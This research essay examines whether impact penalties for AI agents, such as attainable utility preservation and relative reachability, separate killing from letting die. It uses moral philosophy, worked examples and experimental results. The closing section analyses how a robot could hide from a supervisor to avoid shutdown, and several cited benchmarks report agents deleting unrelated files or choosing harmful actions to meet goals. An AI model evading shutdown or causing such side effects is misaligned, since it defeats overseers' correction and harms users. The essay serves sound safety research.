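# Whether impact measures can tell causing harm from failing to prevent it

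## Causing, allowing and the parts of an impact penalty

An impact measure scores how much an artificial agent changes the world, with the aim of keeping those changes small. Designers usually give an agent its task as a reward, a number that rises as the agent does what they want. A robot rewarded for carrying a box across a room has no reason to avoid a vase in its path unless the reward accounts for vases, and nobody can list in advance everything the robot should avoid damaging. Several researchers have therefore proposed subtracting from the reward a general impact penalty that grows as an action moves the world further from some comparison state. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, describe the hope that low impact may be easier to specify than the full range of human values.

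An impact penalty should clearly discourage an agent from killing people. But an agent can also fail to prevent a death that was coming anyway. Most people think the difference between causing a death and failing to prevent one matters, though philosophers have argued about this for more than half a century. Whether an impact penalty assigns the two different values depends on details of its formula that seem minor at first.

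### Killing and letting die

Much of the modern argument goes back to the philosopher Philippa Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), which compares two cases. In one, a mob will kill five hostages unless a judge produces a culprit for some crime, and the judge can save them only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In the other, a runaway tram is heading for five men working on the track, and the driver can only steer it onto another track, where one man is working. In both cases, one death would save five people, yet most people think the driver should steer toward the one man and are appalled by the idea of the judge framing someone.

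Foot explained this by distinguishing negative duties, which are duties not to injure people, from positive duties, which are duties to aid them. The driver will injure someone whichever way he steers, so he should injure as few people as he can. The judge would be injuring one man to aid five others, and the duty to aid people is generally less strict than the duty not to injure them. Foot held that even a strict duty to aid carries less weight than the duty not to injure. For example, a parent may not commit murder to feed starving children.

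Foot's later essay *Killing and Letting Die* redraws the line in terms of the sequence of events that leads to a death, such as a poisoning or a rising tide. Anyone who starts or sustains the sequence is the agent of the death, while anyone who could stop it once it is running, but doesn't, allows the death. Foot illustrates the difference with two stories in which rescuers in a jeep are racing to save five people from the tide. In both, the five live and one other person dies. In Rescue I, the rescuers hear of one more person in danger elsewhere and leave him to die because they have no time to save him too, which Foot holds is permissible. In Rescue II, one person is trapped on a narrow road and the rescuers can reach the five only by driving over him, which Foot holds they may not do.

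The American philosopher James Rachels denied that the distinction between causing and allowing harm has any moral importance in itself. *Active and Passive Euthanasia* gives his argument, which uses the method of a school science experiment. Students can test whether colour affects burning by burning bits of paper that differ only in colour. Rachels wanted two cases that differ only in that one is a killing and the other is letting someone die. In the first, Smith will inherit a fortune if his six-year-old cousin dies, so he drowns the boy in the bath and makes it look like an accident. In the second, Jones also stands to inherit and creeps into the bathroom to drown his cousin, but the boy slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones stands by, ready to push the boy's head back under if necessary, but the boy drowns without his doing anything.

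Smith and Jones have the same motive, the result is the same, and Jones could hardly excuse himself by saying that he only stood there. Rachels concludes that killing is never worse than letting die merely because it is killing. This view, which he calls the Equivalence Thesis, allows that most actual killings are worse than most actual cases of letting die, since murderers tend to have worse motives than doctors who let patients die.

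Foot agreed that Jones acts about as badly as Smith, because adults owe children care and Jones fails in that positive duty as Smith fails in a negative one. But she denied that the two kinds of duty therefore always weigh the same. In the rescue stories, the duty not to injure still holds in circumstances that override the duty to aid.

Shelly Kagan, himself a critic of the distinction, objected to arguing from a single pair of cases. As Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh report in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (2025), he argued that the inference treats the moral status of an act as a sum, to which each factor adds a fixed amount. If that were so, a factor that made no difference in one pair would make no difference anywhere. But factors might combine differently. If they multiplied, for instance, changing one would have no effect whenever another was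 zero. Somebody can also describe another pair of cases, again alike except that one is a killing, in which the killing seems far worse. Foot's rescues are a candidate. If one pair were enough to settle the general question, the other would be too, and they would give opposite answers.

Warren Quinn, who defended the distinction, thought the bathtub cases missed its point. In his view, the distinction concerns how strong a reason someone needs for an act to be permissible. Killing can require a much stronger reason than letting die, even if an unjustified killing and an unjustified letting die are equally wicked. Smith and Jones have no justification at all, so comparing them cannot settle whether Quinn is right.

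### Why doing harm is not the same as acting

Foot warned in 1967 against drawing the line between causing and allowing by whether someone moves or keeps still, though this would be convenient for an engineer because "do nothing" is easy to program. An actor can spoil a performance just by failing to turn up. Movement can also amount to allowing. In an example of Jonathan Bennett's, a potential benefactor rings his attorney to cancel a direct debit, and a child who needed the money starves. Philosophers disagree about how to classify such cases. Foot notes that switching off a respirator is an act, while failing to switch on one that needed restarting every morning would be an omission. She doubts that the moral problem would change with the design of the machine.

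An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a woman who, after a mild earthquake, finds herself lying on the tube of somebody's life-support machine. She stays there, and the patient dies from lack of oxygen. It is at least plausible to say that she killed him, even though she did not move.

Withdrawing aid is even harder to classify. In "Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid" (1993), Jeff McMahan imagined a person leaping from a burning building and a firefighter who places a net underneath. The firefighter then sees two others jump from another window and moves the net to catch them, and the first jumper dies. McMahan counts this as letting die. If an enemy of the jumper takes the net away instead, McMahan counts it as killing. The net is moved in both cases, so the movement alone can't distinguish them. On McMahan's account, an agent who removes protection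 merely allows harm if the agent provided it and it either still needs something from the agent or has not yet begun to work. Otherwise, the agent does harm.

Persson and Savulescu (2005), in *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid*, object that McMahan relies on a moral judgement in what should be a neutral description. For McMahan, a life-support machine still draws on the provider if it uses resources that properly belong to the provider, and "properly belong" is a matter of rights. Their own test avoids moral terms. Roughly, you let something happen if it would have happened just the same had you made no decision about it. By that test, disconnecting a patient from a machine causes his death, because he would otherwise have lived on, although they think disconnecting him is often permissible. A mother who starves her baby lets it die, because the baby would have starved just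 the same had she been unconscious. They accept this result and do not think it makes her conduct any less wrong.

Tests of this type matter here because impact penalties rely on a similar comparison. Alan Donagan proposed one in 1977, based on what would have happened if the agent had not acted at the relevant moment. If the victim would have died anyway, the agent allowed the death. Otherwise, the agent caused it. The usual problem is cases where someone else would have done the same harm in the agent's place. In Frances Howard-Snyder's example, an SS officer named Franz tortures a prisoner to death. If Franz had stayed at home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing in the same way at the same time. The test therefore implies that Franz merely allowed the death, which is absurd.

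### The general formula

Impact penalties are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by collecting rewards. The standard model is a Markov decision process. At each time step $t$, the world is in some state $s_t$. The agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$, and the world moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$, which may depend partly on chance. One possible action is the no-op, which means doing nothing for one time step. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the no-op the same effect as switching the agent off for that step.

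A state also has a value for any goal. The attainable utility of goal $g$ in state $s$, written $V_g(s)$, is the best score the agent could still achieve on $g$ starting from $s$. If the door is locked and the key is at the bottom of a lake, the state has a low value for the goal of leaving the room, even if nobody wants to leave.

With a penalty added, the agent receives at each step

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}).$$

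The term $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state. The function $d$ measures how far the actual new state deviates from it, and the weight $\beta$ scales the penalty for that deviation.

Krakovna and colleagues use a penalty because a flat ban is too rigid. An agent that must never do anything irreversible cannot make an omelette, because that requires breaking eggs. With a sensible $\beta$, the large reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the small gain from walking straight through a vase does not outweigh the penalty for breaking the vase.

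So the penalty sets how much task reward an action must bring in to be worth taking, which makes it a rough counterpart of justification in Quinn's sense. It is only a rough one because the formula contains no rights or duties, and it weighs the penalty against task reward, which might be very large even when the task is trivial. A large enough reward can outweigh any finite penalty. Giving killing a higher penalty than letting die would therefore raise the reward needed to outweigh it, but would not forbid killing.

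### Three baselines

Most of the philosophical weight falls on $s'$. The literature has three main candidates:

- The starting-state baseline, $s'_t = s_0$, is the world as it was when the agent began to operate.
- The initial inaction baseline, $s'_t = s_t^{(0)}$, is the world as it would be now had the agent done nothing since the start.
- The stepwise inaction baseline, $s'_t = s_t^{(t-1)}$, is the world as it would be now had the agent done nothing instead of its latest action.

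Each of them gives the agent a different bad incentive: to block changes that other people make, to undo its own good work, or to do damage without penalty when the same damage would have happened if it had done nothing.

The two inaction baselines closely resemble Donagan's test, and they differ in how much of the agent's conduct we imagine away. The older encyclopedia entry discusses the same choice using the example of somebody who writes a life-saving cheque and then tears it up. If we imagine away only the tearing, the needy person lives, so the tearing looks like a killing. If we imagine away the writing as well, the person dies regardless, so the whole episode looks like letting die. The entry calls the choice somewhat arbitrary, but a programmer still has to make it.

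The stepwise inaction baseline needs one repair before it is usable. Suppose an agent puts a slow poison in someone's tea. One step later the victim is still healthy, so a comparison of the two states finds little amiss. By the time he dies, the poisoning lies in the past that the actual state and the baseline share, so he dies in both. The remedy is an inaction rollout, a prediction of what follows if the agent does nothing from a given state onwards. Krakovna and colleagues run one rollout from the actual state and another from the baseline, and replace each value with a weighted average along the rollout:

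$$RV_g(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, V_g\big(s^{(k)}\big),$$

where $s^{(k)}$ is the state after $k$ further steps of doing nothing, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The poisoned man dies in one rollout and lives in the other, and the action that poisoned him incurs the penalty at the moment the agent takes it.

### What the penalty counts

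The remaining part is $d$, the measure of deviation, and research on impact measures has mostly been a search for one. In "Low impact artificial intelligences" (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein compared the world with one in which nobody ever switches the AI on. They pointed out the basic obstacle, which is that every action rearranges an enormous number of atoms and so has a huge impact by a naive count. One of their proposals was to describe the world by billions of coarser facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange, and to penalise an AI for shifting them.

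An impact measure's results depend heavily on which facts it counts. Naiff and Goel retell an argument about an AI whose actions have very slightly unbalanced the Earth, so that over a billion years the planets will drift from their present orbits. Measured by displaced mass, this drift is a far larger impact than killing every human being. Without some view of which facts are worth counting, an impact measure can rank a massacre below a trivial astronomical change.

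An older approach, from work on safe exploration, bases the penalty only on whether the agent can still return to a particular state. Once return is impossible, the penalty is at its maximum, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no extra penalty for breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues introduced relative reachability in 2018 to fix this. It measures how much harder each possible state has become to reach than it would have been from the baseline, and averages the losses.

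The researchers tested the difference in a small grid world where a box blocks the agent's way to a goal. The quickest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays permanently, and a slightly longer route pushes it somewhere it can be recovered from. Neither route lets the agent restore the exact starting position, so the older measure gave both the maximum penalty and the agent took the quicker route. With relative reachability, it took the longer route under all three baselines. Because these were toy environments and the researchers chose the best-performing $\beta$ for each penalty, the result shows that the measure can work but is little evidence of how often it would.

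Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner developed in 2018 and set out with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli in "Conservative agency via attainable utility preservation" (2019), replaced the list of states with a set of auxiliary goals, meaning goals other than the task. It tracks how well the agent could still pursue each of them, and it brought in the stepwise inaction baseline. Krakovna and colleagues then showed that their measure and Turner's are instances of one formula:

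$$d(s; s') = \sum_{g} w_g\, f\big(V_g(s') - V_g(s)\big).$$

For each goal $g$, take its value in the baseline, subtract its value in the actual state, apply a function $f$, weight the result by $w_g$ and add everything up. Relative reachability has one goal for every state, the goal of getting there. The function $f$ settles how changes in different directions combine:

- An absolute penalty, $f(x) = |x|$, counts any change in attainability, up or down.
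- A loss-only penalty, $f(x) = \max(x, 0)$, counts decreases and ignores increases. (The papers call this version truncated.)

Suppose an agent pushes a cabinet across a draughty doorway. The agent's best possible score for leaving the room falls from 10 to 6, and its best possible score for keeping the room warm rises from 3 to 5. With a weight of one half on each goal, the absolute penalty is (4 + 2)/2 = 3 and the loss-only penalty is 4/2 = 2. As published, attainable utility preservation uses the absolute version and relative reachability uses the loss-only version, but either measure can use either version.

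The formula has no term for people. A death affects the score only by changing some $V_g$, which measures the agent's own ability to achieve an auxiliary goal $g$. For example, a man's death could lower $V_g$ if he could have opened a door for the agent. If no auxiliary goal depends on him, his death does not change the score, whether the agent caused it or failed to prevent it.

### The question in exact terms

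In two cases, the same person dies at the same moment, leaving the world in the same state $s$. In the first, the person was safe until the agent's action killed him. In the second, something other than the agent is about to kill him, and the agent could save him but does not. The baseline is $s'_{\text{cause}}$ in the first case and $s'_{\text{allow}}$ in the second. Since $s$ is the same in both, the penalties can differ only if the baselines differ in a way that matters under the chosen goals and $f$. Which choices of baseline, of $f$, and of the goals and abilities behind $V_g$ make $d(s; s'_{\text{cause}})$ different from $d(s; s'_{\text{allow}})$, and which is larger when they differ?

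## A killing, an unprevented death and a rescue, scored side by side

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is a convenient test case because the paper that introduced it gives a complete formula and experiments that change its parts one at a time. Adding a rescue to the killing and the unprevented death helps show what AUP's absolute penalty does, because a rescuer changes what would have happened as much as a killer does, but in the opposite direction.

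### The AUP formula

Let $Q_g(s, a)$ be the best score the agent can still achieve on auxiliary goal $g$ if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and pursues nothing but $g$ afterwards. This is essentially the attainable utility of whatever state the action leads to. Writing $\varnothing$ for the no-op, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, define the penalty as

$$\text{PENALTY}(s,a) = \sum_{g} \big|\,Q_g(s,a) - Q_g(s,\varnothing)\,\big|.$$

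This is the general formula with equal weights, an absolute penalty and the stepwise baseline. If the action is the no-op, the two terms for each goal are identical, so the penalty is zero regardless of what happens while the agent waits or which goals the designer picks. An agent that does nothing while somebody dies therefore incurs no penalty for that step.

The raw sum means little, because the units of the auxiliary goals are arbitrary. Multiplying every score by a hundred would change nothing about how to pursue the goals, but it would make the penalty a hundred times larger. Turner and colleagues therefore divide by the total score that would remain attainable after doing nothing:

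$$\text{SCALE}(s) = \sum_{g} Q_g(s,\varnothing).$$

This version of the scale needs auxiliary rewards that are always positive. The agent then receives

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{PENALTY}(s,a)}{\text{SCALE}(s)}.$$

The weight $\lambda$ corresponds to $\beta$ in the general formula. It roughly expresses how badly the designer thinks the task reward $R$ might be misspecified.

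### Ten goals and one life

Suppose an agent has ten auxiliary goals, and the best it could score on each is 1 as long as a certain woman is alive. Six of the goals depend on her, perhaps because she knows the door codes. If she dies, the best possible score falls to 0 on those six and stays at 1 on the other four. Suppose also that a single step settles whether she lives, since deaths that take several steps add complications. The example is hypothetical, and its arithmetic doesn't come from any of the papers.

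- Killing: she is safe if the agent does nothing, which leaves goals worth 10 in total. After the agent kills her, they are worth 4. The penalty is 6.
- Letting die: she is about to die and the agent does nothing. The penalty is 0. It is also 0 if the agent gets on with its task instead, provided the task doesn't affect the ten goals.
- Rescuing: she is about to die, so doing nothing would leave goals worth 4. The agent saves her and they are worth 10. The penalty is again 6.

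A loss-only penalty ignores the increase in the last case, so the rescue scores 0. The starting-state baseline always compares the outcome with goals worth 10, because she was alive at the start. Both deaths score 6 and the rescue scores 0, whether or not the penalty counts gains.

| Comparison and penalty | Killing | Letting die | Rescuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise baseline, absolute penalty (AUP) | 6 | 0 | 6 |
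| Stepwise baseline, loss-only penalty | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Starting-state baseline, either penalty | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The initial inaction baseline gives the same figures as the stepwise one here, as long as the agent has done nothing earlier that affects her.

Under AUP, killing scores worse than letting die, as most people would want, but rescuing scores exactly as badly as killing. If killing someone moves the world from one state to another, saving the same person moves it from the second state to the first. Swapping the two states doesn't change the absolute value of the difference between them, so no choice of auxiliary goals can avoid this result before the division by the scale.

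The loss-only penalty works as a repair only if the woman is useful to the agent. If she were guarding a storeroom and her death made six goals achievable instead of unachievable, the killing would score 0. Turner and colleagues chose to count gains mainly because of a related problem with off switches.

In Rachels's bathtub cases, Smith drowns his young cousin, while Jones watches his own young cousin drown. Suppose six of the ten goals depend on the boy in each case. Either stepwise penalty scores Smith 6 and Jones 0. The starting-state baseline scores both men 6, as the Equivalence Thesis would suggest for cases that differ only in whether the man kills the boy or lets him die. Of the three options, only this baseline lets the agent lower its penalty by rescuing somebody, but it also gives the agent the same reason to stop changes that people want.

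The stepwise baseline doesn't always detect killing either, because it has the same weakness as Donagan's test. If Jones had held the boy under when the boy was going to drown anyway, Jones would still score 0, and so would Howard-Snyder's SS officer.

### What the scale does to a rescue

The table leaves out the division by the scale, which is the total that remains attainable after doing nothing. With that division included, AUP penalises the rescue more heavily than the killing. The scale is 10 when the woman is safe and only 4 when she is about to die. Suppose the agent can earn a task reward of 1 in each case and $\lambda = 0.67$, the default in the paper's experiments.

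| | Penalty | Scale | Penalty divided by scale | Cost at λ = 0.67 | Left of a task reward of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | 6 | 10 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Letting die | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Rescuing | 6 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.005 | about 0 |

If killing were the only way to earn that reward, the agent would score higher by killing than by doing nothing. A rescue would score very slightly lower than doing nothing if it were the only way to earn the reward, and about 1 lower if it earned no task reward.

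The penalty for the rescue almost exactly cancels the reward only by coincidence, but rescuing is penalized more than killing in general. If a death removes a fraction $p$ of everything the agent could attain, the penalty is $\lambda p$ for killing and $\lambda p/(1-p)$ for rescuing. As $p$ approaches 1, the penalty for killing approaches $\lambda$ while the penalty for rescuing grows without limit, so the bias against saving a person gets stronger the more the agent's goals depend on them.

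The penalty for a killing is limited because the agent's value for each auxiliary goal can't fall below zero. Turner and colleagues reached this limit in a harmless setting. In most of their test environments, reaching the goal ended the episode, so the value of every auxiliary goal dropped to zero and the agent's net reward was $1 - \lambda$. When $\lambda$ was above 1, the agent never reached the goal. In the ten-goal example, $\lambda$ would have to exceed about 1.67 before the penalty for a killing outweighed a reward of 1. At that setting, the penalty for the rescue would be 2.5.

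The imbalance also depends on where each goal's zero is set. Adding 1 to every goal's attainable score in every state changes nothing about the woman or the agent's abilities. The six goals now fall from 2 to 1 when the woman dies, so the penalties before scaling are still 6. But the scales become 20 and 14, so the scaled penalty is $0.30\lambda$ for the killing and about $0.43\lambda$ for the rescue.

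The paper offers a second way to scale: dividing by the penalty of some mild action, such as making one paperclip. If making the paperclip has a penalty of 0.5 whether or not the woman is in danger, the killing and the rescue both come to 12 paperclips' worth of impact. Scaling this way removes the difference between them. It also removes the dependence on the zero point, since adding a constant to a goal's scores changes neither penalty. The designer would need a new $\lambda$, and a rescue would still be penalized as much as a killing because the penalty still uses an absolute value.

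### Shimi's question

The blog post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) compared the three baselines. Vika is Victoria Krakovna, first author of the relative reachability paper. In a July 2020 comment on the post, the alignment researcher Adam Shimi asked her whether an impact measure should put a value on the baseline itself. He pointed out that what happens by default is sometimes what should happen, but it can also be a pedestrian's death.

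Krakovna answered that the baseline only represents what happens by default. It is meant to filter out effects that the agent didn't cause, so that the agent has no reason to interfere with them. Defining what *should* happen would usually require human input for each environment, which impact measures are meant to avoid.

Shimi wrote that inaction that kills a person feels different to him from inaction that doesn't, and he wanted to know whether impact measures took any account of the difference. The worry is reasonable, because some inaction seems to amount to killing while some seems to be at most a failure to save.

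Krakovna said they didn't. She compared the do-nothing baseline to a world in which nobody ever deploys the agent. A death in that world is neither the agent's responsibility nor part of its impact. She suspected that Shimi's intuition came partly from the word "killing", which suggests responsibility, and asked whether his question would still stand without that word.

I think it survives. Suppose two robots are each outside a room that is filling with smoke, with a person inside. The first robot had nothing to do with the danger. The second locked the door an hour ago in the course of its task and could unlock it now. If both stand still, both score 0 for doing so under the stepwise baseline, though the second might have incurred a penalty when it locked the door if it could foresee the fire.

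Krakovna's own comparison is with what would have happened if nobody had deployed the robot. The person would still have died without the first robot but would have walked out without the second, so with the numbers from the ten-goal example, the first scores 0 and the second scores 6. Her reply therefore contains a good part of the distinction that Shimi was asking for, and we can state it without the word "killing". But it supports the initial inaction baseline, not the stepwise baseline that AUP uses.

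Krakovna had reached a similar view of the baselines through a different argument. She argued in her post that the stepwise baseline gives an agent no reason to undo a danger it has set up. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), she said she no longer considered that baseline the right choice, although she didn't have a good answer for what should replace it.

Her comparison also has a gap, because a world without the agent can differ from a world in which the agent does nothing. Suppose a swimming pool replaces its lifeguard with a robot. If the robot does nothing from the moment it turns on, a swimmer drowns, so letting her drown scores 0 under either inaction baseline. If the pool had never bought the robot, the lifeguard would have saved her. In toy environments, "doing nothing" means taking the no-op action, but Krakovna acknowledged on AXRP that its meaning is much less clear in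 the real world.

Shimi's proposals also have problems. Valuing the baseline requires someone to supply the values, and Turner asked in the thread how anyone would know what should happen. Shimi then suggested comparing both options with the current state, at least in the pedestrian case, since a death would presumably be a bigger change than braking. In the ten-goal example, the woman is alive in the current state, so the scores match the starting-state row, with 6 for killing, 6 for letting die and 0 for rescuing. The agent would have a reason to save her, but the measure would no longer separate killing from letting die. Turner liked the idea but said it would give agents a strong incentive to avoid shutdown.

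He also suggested training a deliberately simple policy and using it to represent inaction, so that the baseline would reflect what normally happens. If the simple policy pulls drowning people out of the water, leaving them there deviates from it and receives a penalty of 6. Whoever trains the policy would be deciding which rescues count as normal, so the baseline would still depend on some human judgement about what should happen.

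### Where the six comes from

All of these scores rest on the assumption that six goals depend on the woman. In the same thread, Stuart Armstrong, who had earlier worked on impact measures, argued that a measure needs some information about what its facts mean. For example, it is bad for a pedestrian to go from alive to dead but fine for a pigeon to go from the road into the air. Krakovna replied that option-based measures already capture this difference, since hitting a pedestrian eliminates more options than startling a pigeon.

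Koen Holtman, another commenter, described an agent that must drive over one human, some number of pigeons or some number of cats, and asked whether anyone could really derive people's views on that choice from a count of lost options. Krakovna clarified that she wanted to use as little knowledge of human preferences as possible, but thought it unlikely that impact measures could do without it. She hoped agents might learn much of it by observing how people have arranged the world. Turner agreed that handling ordinary side effects would eventually require such knowledge, and gave the example of vases on the other side of the planet, which would never affect the agent's own attainable scores.

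A person can also be on the other side of the planet, in which case their row in the table is 0, 0, 0. Turner, though, mainly hoped that impact measures would stop very capable agents from seizing power, and he thought this might not require any knowledge of what people value.

### A pacing human in the way

The scores so far come from arithmetic, which is easy to get wrong. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, told Krakovna that he had once worked out on paper what relative reachability would do in one of his own examples and later realised he was "totally wrong". Small-scale experiments exist for the killing column.

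Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid worlds. The agent could move in four directions or do nothing, and in most of the worlds it earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square. Each world also had one side effect that the agent should avoid. In Damage, a human paces back and forth between the agent and the goal, and the agent removes the human from the grid by bumping into them. If the agent caused the side effect, the researchers subtracted 2 from its performance score, but the agent never saw this deduction.

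The thirty auxiliary goals contained no information about humans. For each trial, the researchers generated each one by assigning a random number between 0 and 1 to every possible configuration of the grid. Random goals still work because removing the human makes every configuration with a human in it unreachable, and some of the thirty goals will have had their best scores there. The agent learned how attainable each goal was over 6,000 practice episodes, exploring entirely at random for the first 4,000.

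The researchers then compared seven agents. The full AUP agent planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its world. Three variants each changed one design choice, using the starting-state baseline, the initial inaction baseline or a loss-only penalty. The other three were an AUP agent that learned without a model, an agent that used relative reachability and an ordinary agent with no penalty.

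The ordinary agent walked straight into the human, and the other six reached the goal without touching the human. This fits the first column of the table, where killing scores 6 whatever the baseline and whether or not gains count. Damage therefore can't help anyone choose between the six versions, but they behaved differently in other worlds. The starting-state agent, for instance, blocked a pallet on its way to a worker, and the initial inaction agent saved a vase and then put it back on the conveyor belt.

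Damage is a fairly easy test, because the agent can reach its goal without hurting anybody. The safe and harmful routes earn the same reward, so even a small penalty is enough to favour the safe one. The result doesn't show that the agent would give up its reward to avoid killing someone, and the calculation with $\lambda = 0.67$ suggests that it might not. The human is also never in danger from anything except the agent, so the agent can't let the human die or rescue them from another threat.

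AUP did not need thirty goals; five random ones were enough in the world with a crate that could get stuck in a corner. Turner and colleagues took this as evidence that the ability to achieve one goal tends to rise and fall with the ability to achieve others. If that holds more widely, six out of ten may be a low estimate of how many goals suffer when something large goes wrong near the agent, though this would not help with the person on the other side of the planet.

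### SafeLife

A grid world with a few dozen states is far simpler than anything people would deploy. A year later, in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tried AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of states built on Conway's Game of Life. In Conway's game, cells on a grid come alive, survive or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. A SafeLife agent moves through this grid and earns reward for a task such as creating grey cells in marked areas or removing red ones. Green cells are irrelevant to the task, and the researchers counted damage to green patterns as the side effect.

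The researchers used a single auxiliary goal because learning the attainability of thirty random goals would have taken far too much data. They let the agent wander at random for 100,000 steps, trained a small network to compress what the agent saw into a single number, and made that number the auxiliary goal. They then compared the AUP agent with one trained on the task reward alone using PPO, a standard training algorithm.

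| Task | AUP's side effects, compared with the ordinary agent's | AUP's reward, compared with the ordinary agent's |
|---|---|---|
| Creating cells, few green patterns | 27.8% | higher |
| Creating cells, more green patterns | 63% | lower |
| Creating cells while others spawn at random | 39% | 111% |
| Removing red cells | about 75% | about equal |

The researchers believed this was the first time a method with no knowledge of the task had reduced side effects in a complex environment while still earning competitive reward. But one auxiliary goal worked better than four or eight, the opposite of what the grid worlds had suggested. When the researchers raised $\lambda$ far enough, the agent stopped moving. They evaluated the agents in the main comparison on the same environments used for training, and side effects tended to increase when agents trained on a wider variety.

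A cruder penalty, which counted how many cells differed from their initial values, also did surprisingly well. The agent using it caused less damage than the AUP agent on two of the tasks, though it earned less reward. In three of the four tasks, little changes unless the agent changes it, so the starting state and the inaction baseline are nearly the same, and there is almost no harm for the agent to fail to prevent. When cells spawned at random, the agent with the crude penalty usually earned no reward.

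SafeLife can't test how impact measures treat unprevented harm, because its own side-effect score uses an initial inaction baseline with an absolute penalty. At the end of each episode, it compares the green cells with the pattern that would have developed had the world "evolved naturally", without the agent. If a green pattern was going to die out anyway, an agent that leaves it alone gets a perfect score, and an agent that saves it gets a worse one.

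A trained agent may also not behave as the ten-goal arithmetic suggests. In a note added later to the web version of *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner called it a misconception to treat reward functions as specifying an agent's goals. In his view, reward shapes the agent during training, and the agent need not pursue it afterwards. The planning agents in the grid worlds calculated the penalty before each move, but a network trained with the penalty may only have picked up habits that tended to keep it low.

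### Recent tests of language-model agents

Most current work on side effects concerns language models that operate software. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies the form of AUP's penalty to such agents, replacing the auxiliary goals with scores from a group of overseers. Benchmarks in this area generally test for damage an agent does while completing an innocent task.

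*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) calls this "harmful success". It covers coding agents that do what the user asked but also delete unrelated files, weaken access controls or corrupt data. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a similar benchmark with 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, in which an agent might write to the wrong object or contact someone it shouldn't. Across eleven models, 15.2% of runs contained a violation, rising to 38.8% on tasks with ambiguous instructions. Among models with similar task completion rates, violation rates differed by a factor of 4.7. The failures listed in both benchmarks are things the agent did, so these figures are useful for measuring harm caused.

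In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) come closer to the issue by examining the state of the world as well as the agent's conduct. In most evaluations, a language model reads the record of what the agent did. Setia and colleagues added a second judge that could inspect the environment. In two test environments, the two judges together caught 94% of confirmed harms, compared with 53% for the judge that read the record. On a third, OS-Harm, the figures were 77% and 67%.

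An evaluator who inspects the environment could in principle find harm that the agent merely allowed, since a deleted file is missing no matter who deleted it. But for the same reason, the evaluator can't determine from the final state alone whether the agent caused the loss or failed to prevent it. That requires a record of what happened or an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, and the estimate again depends on the choice of baseline.

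*ManagerBench* (2025) examines choices rather than accidents. Many of the models it tested chose harmful actions to meet operational goals. Their ratings of the options' harmfulness broadly agreed with human judges' ratings, so the problem was not a failure to recognise harm. This is a reason to want a penalty that affects what an agent does and not just what it knows. However, the finding covers only harmful actions, not failures to rescue.

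Of these recent tests, only *OMIT the Action* (2026) separates acting from not acting. It measures omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from an action more harshly than equal harm from inaction. The test presents each dilemma twice with the default reversed. In a dilemma about surgery, for example, one version has the operation already scheduled and the model can intervene to stop it, while in the other the operation will happen only if the model arranges it. A model whose answers consistently support the operation should intervene only in the second version. A model that intervenes in neither is favouring inaction, since its two answers lead to opposite outcomes.

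These answers are about hypothetical cases, so they don't show what an agent would do with a real computer. But the paired design would suit a test of side effects. In one task, an agent could free up disk space by deleting a colleague's only copy of a file. In the other, a scheduled clean-up is about to delete the same file, and the agent notices in time to cancel it. If the agent deletes the file in the first task and ignores the clean-up in the second, the colleague loses the same work both times, but AUP would penalise the agent only for the first loss. It would also penalise the agent for cancelling the clean-up if the file mattered to any of its auxiliary goals.

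## The off switch: why gains are penalised as well as losses

If AUP penalised only losses, it would usually not penalise rescues, and Turner knew the case for this change. In *Worrying about the Vase*, a blog post he wrote before AUP, he objects that one earlier kind of measure penalises fixing a vase as much as breaking it. He quotes Krakovna's remark that breaking the vase is "clearly worse" than preventing it from being broken. AUP's designers accepted the same symmetry because of the off switch.

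### Escaping shutdown counts as a gain

Turner and colleagues describe reward design as a repeated game. The designers write a reward function, the agent optimises it, and the designers correct whatever they got wrong. For this to work, the agent must remain able to do the corrected task, which is why losses matter. A robot that has smashed the factory's equipment can't make widgets, however good its next reward function is. The designers must also remain able to correct the reward function, and they can't if the robot avoids them.

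Suppose a robot is painting vases the wrong colour and a supervisor is walking over to switch it off. If the robot does nothing, it will soon be off and unable to achieve anything, so its attainable utility for every goal will be zero. If it hides, it stays on and keeps its abilities, so its attainable utilities are higher than if it had done nothing. A penalty that counts only losses is therefore zero, and the robot can go on earning reward for painting vases the wrong colour.

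Hiding from the supervisor is the same kind of event as a rescue, because in both the agent prevents a loss that would otherwise have occurred. Saving the woman in the ten-goal example raised the total from 4 to 10, and hiding would raise it from 0 to 10. The formula does not record whose loss was prevented, so ignoring increases penalises neither action and counting them penalises both.

An absolute penalty also discourages a robot from switching itself off when nobody else was going to, because doing so lowers its attainable utilities. Turner and colleagues wanted an agent that accepts shutdown but doesn't seek it.

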